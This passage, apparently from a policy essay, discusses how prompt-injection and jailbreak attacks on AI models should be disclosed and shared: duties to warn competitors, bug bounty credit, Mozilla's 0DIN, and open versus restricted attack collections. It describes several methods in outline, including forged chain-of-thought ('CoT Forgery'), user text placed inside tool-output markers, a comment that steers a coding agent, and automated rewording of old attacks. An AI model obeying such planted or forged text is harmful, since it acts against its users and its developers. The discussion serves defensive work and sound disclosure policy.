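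This sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also covers less than the list of examples suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to national security and public safety risks, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Fake reasoning might qualify because it also gets models to answer dangerous requests, but a comment that makes an agent close a GitHub issue almost certainly would not.

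Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cursor, Nvidia and the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models are not members. A member can therefore share everything the agreement covers without informing most makers of AI tools.

### Whether a developer should warn its competitors

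OpenAI has not said publicly that it notified other developers about fake reasoning, though it may have told the Forum's other members privately. The only disclosure it reports in the announcement is about the vending-machine agent.

The case for a duty to warn depends partly on whether other companies' models were vulnerable, and there is little published evidence about this. Wallace and colleagues state that the attack reliably works on "a wide range of models" but don't name any from other companies. Ye and colleagues write in their online account that the attack worked on every model they tested, but all six in the paper came from OpenAI, whose models had an unusually distinctive reasoning style at the time. An attacker would probably have to imitate a different style for each company's models.

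The underlying weakness does appear elsewhere. Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes text to. They tested four models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with user-written text placed inside the markers reserved for tool output. The probes still gave the text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from the user. An attack exploiting this confusion could therefore work on other companies' models, even if the exact wording would have to change.

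A developer has some good reasons not to report every attack. An automated red-teamer can produce thousands, most of them variations on a few methods. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak, and companies may worry about the legal consequences of sharing. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that responsible sharing needs clearer frameworks and protections, and notes that developers can voluntarily brief governments on early red-teaming results.

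These reasons don't justify silence about a class of attack that works reliably and exploits something other models probably share. The developer can report the class in one message, and it loses little by doing so once its own model resists the attack. It should tell other vendors before it publishes, because otherwise attackers and vendors will learn the method at the same time. The developer doesn't need to know whether the attack works on a competitor's model, because the competitor can easily test that.

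The message should explain why the attack works and include examples. Ye and colleagues write that leading closed models now mostly resist CoT Forgery, but seem to do so by learning to distrust their own reasoning. This could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. A vendor that receives only examples is likely to train the same shallow defence. With the explanation, it can at least try to make its model track where text came from, though nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably.

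### When an outside finder has to tell everyone

Outside finders have less support than companies do. Longpre and colleagues recall that AI researchers asked them several times where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. They often answered that the researchers should use several systems with different forms. Eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations in some way, but recipients do not pass reports on by default.

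A finder also has to reconcile each company's rules. Anthropic asks researchers to report a vulnerability separately to every affected AI service, but it also tells them not to disclose the vulnerability's existence or details to any third party without its written permission. It adds that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities, so it probably doesn't mean to stop them from warning another vendor about that vendor's own product. A cautious finder can mention only one product in each report, but then the vendors won't learn from the reports that they need to coordinate their publication dates.

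### Credit and consent

A vendor that trains its model on a reported attack is arguably doing what the finder asked, since the training should block the attack. The finder has less clearly agreed to let the vendor train an attacker model on the report or share the attack with competitors. Bounty terms should explicitly address all three uses. Without such terms, a finder can set conditions before sending the working example, though the vendor may then decline to pay.

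Entrants in OpenAI's contest had less reason to be surprised if others later used their findings. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a summary of the contest's requirements, teams could submit up to five distinct issues and had to upload their findings as structured datasets on Kaggle, the site that hosted the contest. The contest also rewarded entrants who shared their tools. These conditions encouraged reuse, but a developer that trains on an entry can still name the people who wrote it.

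Vendors' rules on credit fit software repairs better than retraining. In a 2024 version of its Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. It is unclear whether new model weights count as such a change. OpenAI also promises credit under its CVE policy, which excludes jailbreaks and similar problems with model behaviour. Someone whose attack improves the next model may therefore get neither a CVE record nor a mention in an advisory.

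The finder also has no obvious way to learn of the improvement. A vendor could send a short note when the retrained model ships, with the attack's success rate before and after. This would take almost no effort, and it would encourage the finder, who knows the attack best, to check whether a new wording gets through.

### Selling an attack to 0DIN

Finders can also go to Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys attacks on many companies' products and passes them on. According to a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, 0DIN accepts reports about any AI system, coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but does not accept anonymous reports.

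This appeals to someone who finds a weakness in several products, because they can deal with one buyer that already handles all of them, but they give up some control over who sees the attack and when. 0DIN also accumulates a collection of attacks that criminals would like to have, so how well it protects the collection matters as much as whom it shares the attacks with.

### The case for open collections

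The strongest argument for publishing attack collections is that it helps small developers, since large ones already have such collections. OpenAI can generate its own attacks with GPT-Red, and members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange theirs. A company with ten employees and a popular coding agent can do neither, but with a public collection it can at least test its product against known attacks before each release.

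Independent testers need this material too, because they have to compare defences on the same attacks and often find things that vendors miss. Ye and Cui were independent researchers when they developed CoT Forgery, and Durner counts more than 600 submissions to the contest they entered. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. The developers of those two models had evidently not tried enough combinations of these techniques.

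Publishing attacks also lets people check a vendor's claims, which customers couldn't do if only vendors had the attacks. Promptfoo lists CoT Forgery in its public catalogue of attacks, links to the code, and labels the success rates as the authors' own measurements. A customer can use the code to measure the success rate on the model it runs.

### The case for restricted access

Attackers can use a published collection of attacks the day it appears, while a vendor first has to train, test and ship a new model. A small vendor that builds on another company's model has to wait for that company to do this. The companies that would benefit most from an open collection are therefore often the slowest to protect their users from the attacks in it.

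An attacker with a thousand different attacks does not need any one of them to be reliable, since a retrained model still obeys occasionally. Attacks that no longer work can still be useful, because an attacker can have a model reword them, as the AutoPI experiments showed. Testing a collection against current models before publishing it therefore shows only that those exact texts have stopped working.

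The strength of this argument depends on whether criminals use published research. Nakibly and Babo found weak attacks on GitHub even though researchers had already published much stronger methods, which suggests that many attackers don't yet use the research. But weak attacks may have been enough against the agents those attackers targeted, and language models are making it easier to turn a paper into a working attack.

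On balance, descriptions of methods and older attacks should be public, because determined attackers can recreate them and small vendors would otherwise lack access to them. Attacks that still work on widely used products are better shared under restricted access, provided that vendors outside the large companies' group can apply. A trained attacker model as strong as GPT-Red should stay private for now, because it would keep producing new attacks after vendors had dealt with the old ones.

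### Options in between

Several organisations already use arrangements between full release and secrecy. The AI Now Institute's public code replaces the hostile program with a harmless one, so readers can still confirm that an agent runs a program it shouldn't. But AI Now still has to decide which researchers may have the original, and an attacker needs little skill to write another hostile program.

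OpenAI released the tasks and checking programs from IH-Challenge, which other developers can use to generate attacks against their own models. This gives developers attacks suited to the model they want to protect without giving criminals ready-made attack text. But a company that only builds a harness usually can't afford to run an attacker and retrain the model, or has no way to do so.

A tester can also keep the attacks private and publish only the results, as Gray Swan does in its public assessments. A small vendor can use the scores to choose a more resistant model without seeing any attacks. But if its own product does badly, its engineers can't tell from a score which text got through, so they still need someone to show them a few of the attacks in confidence.
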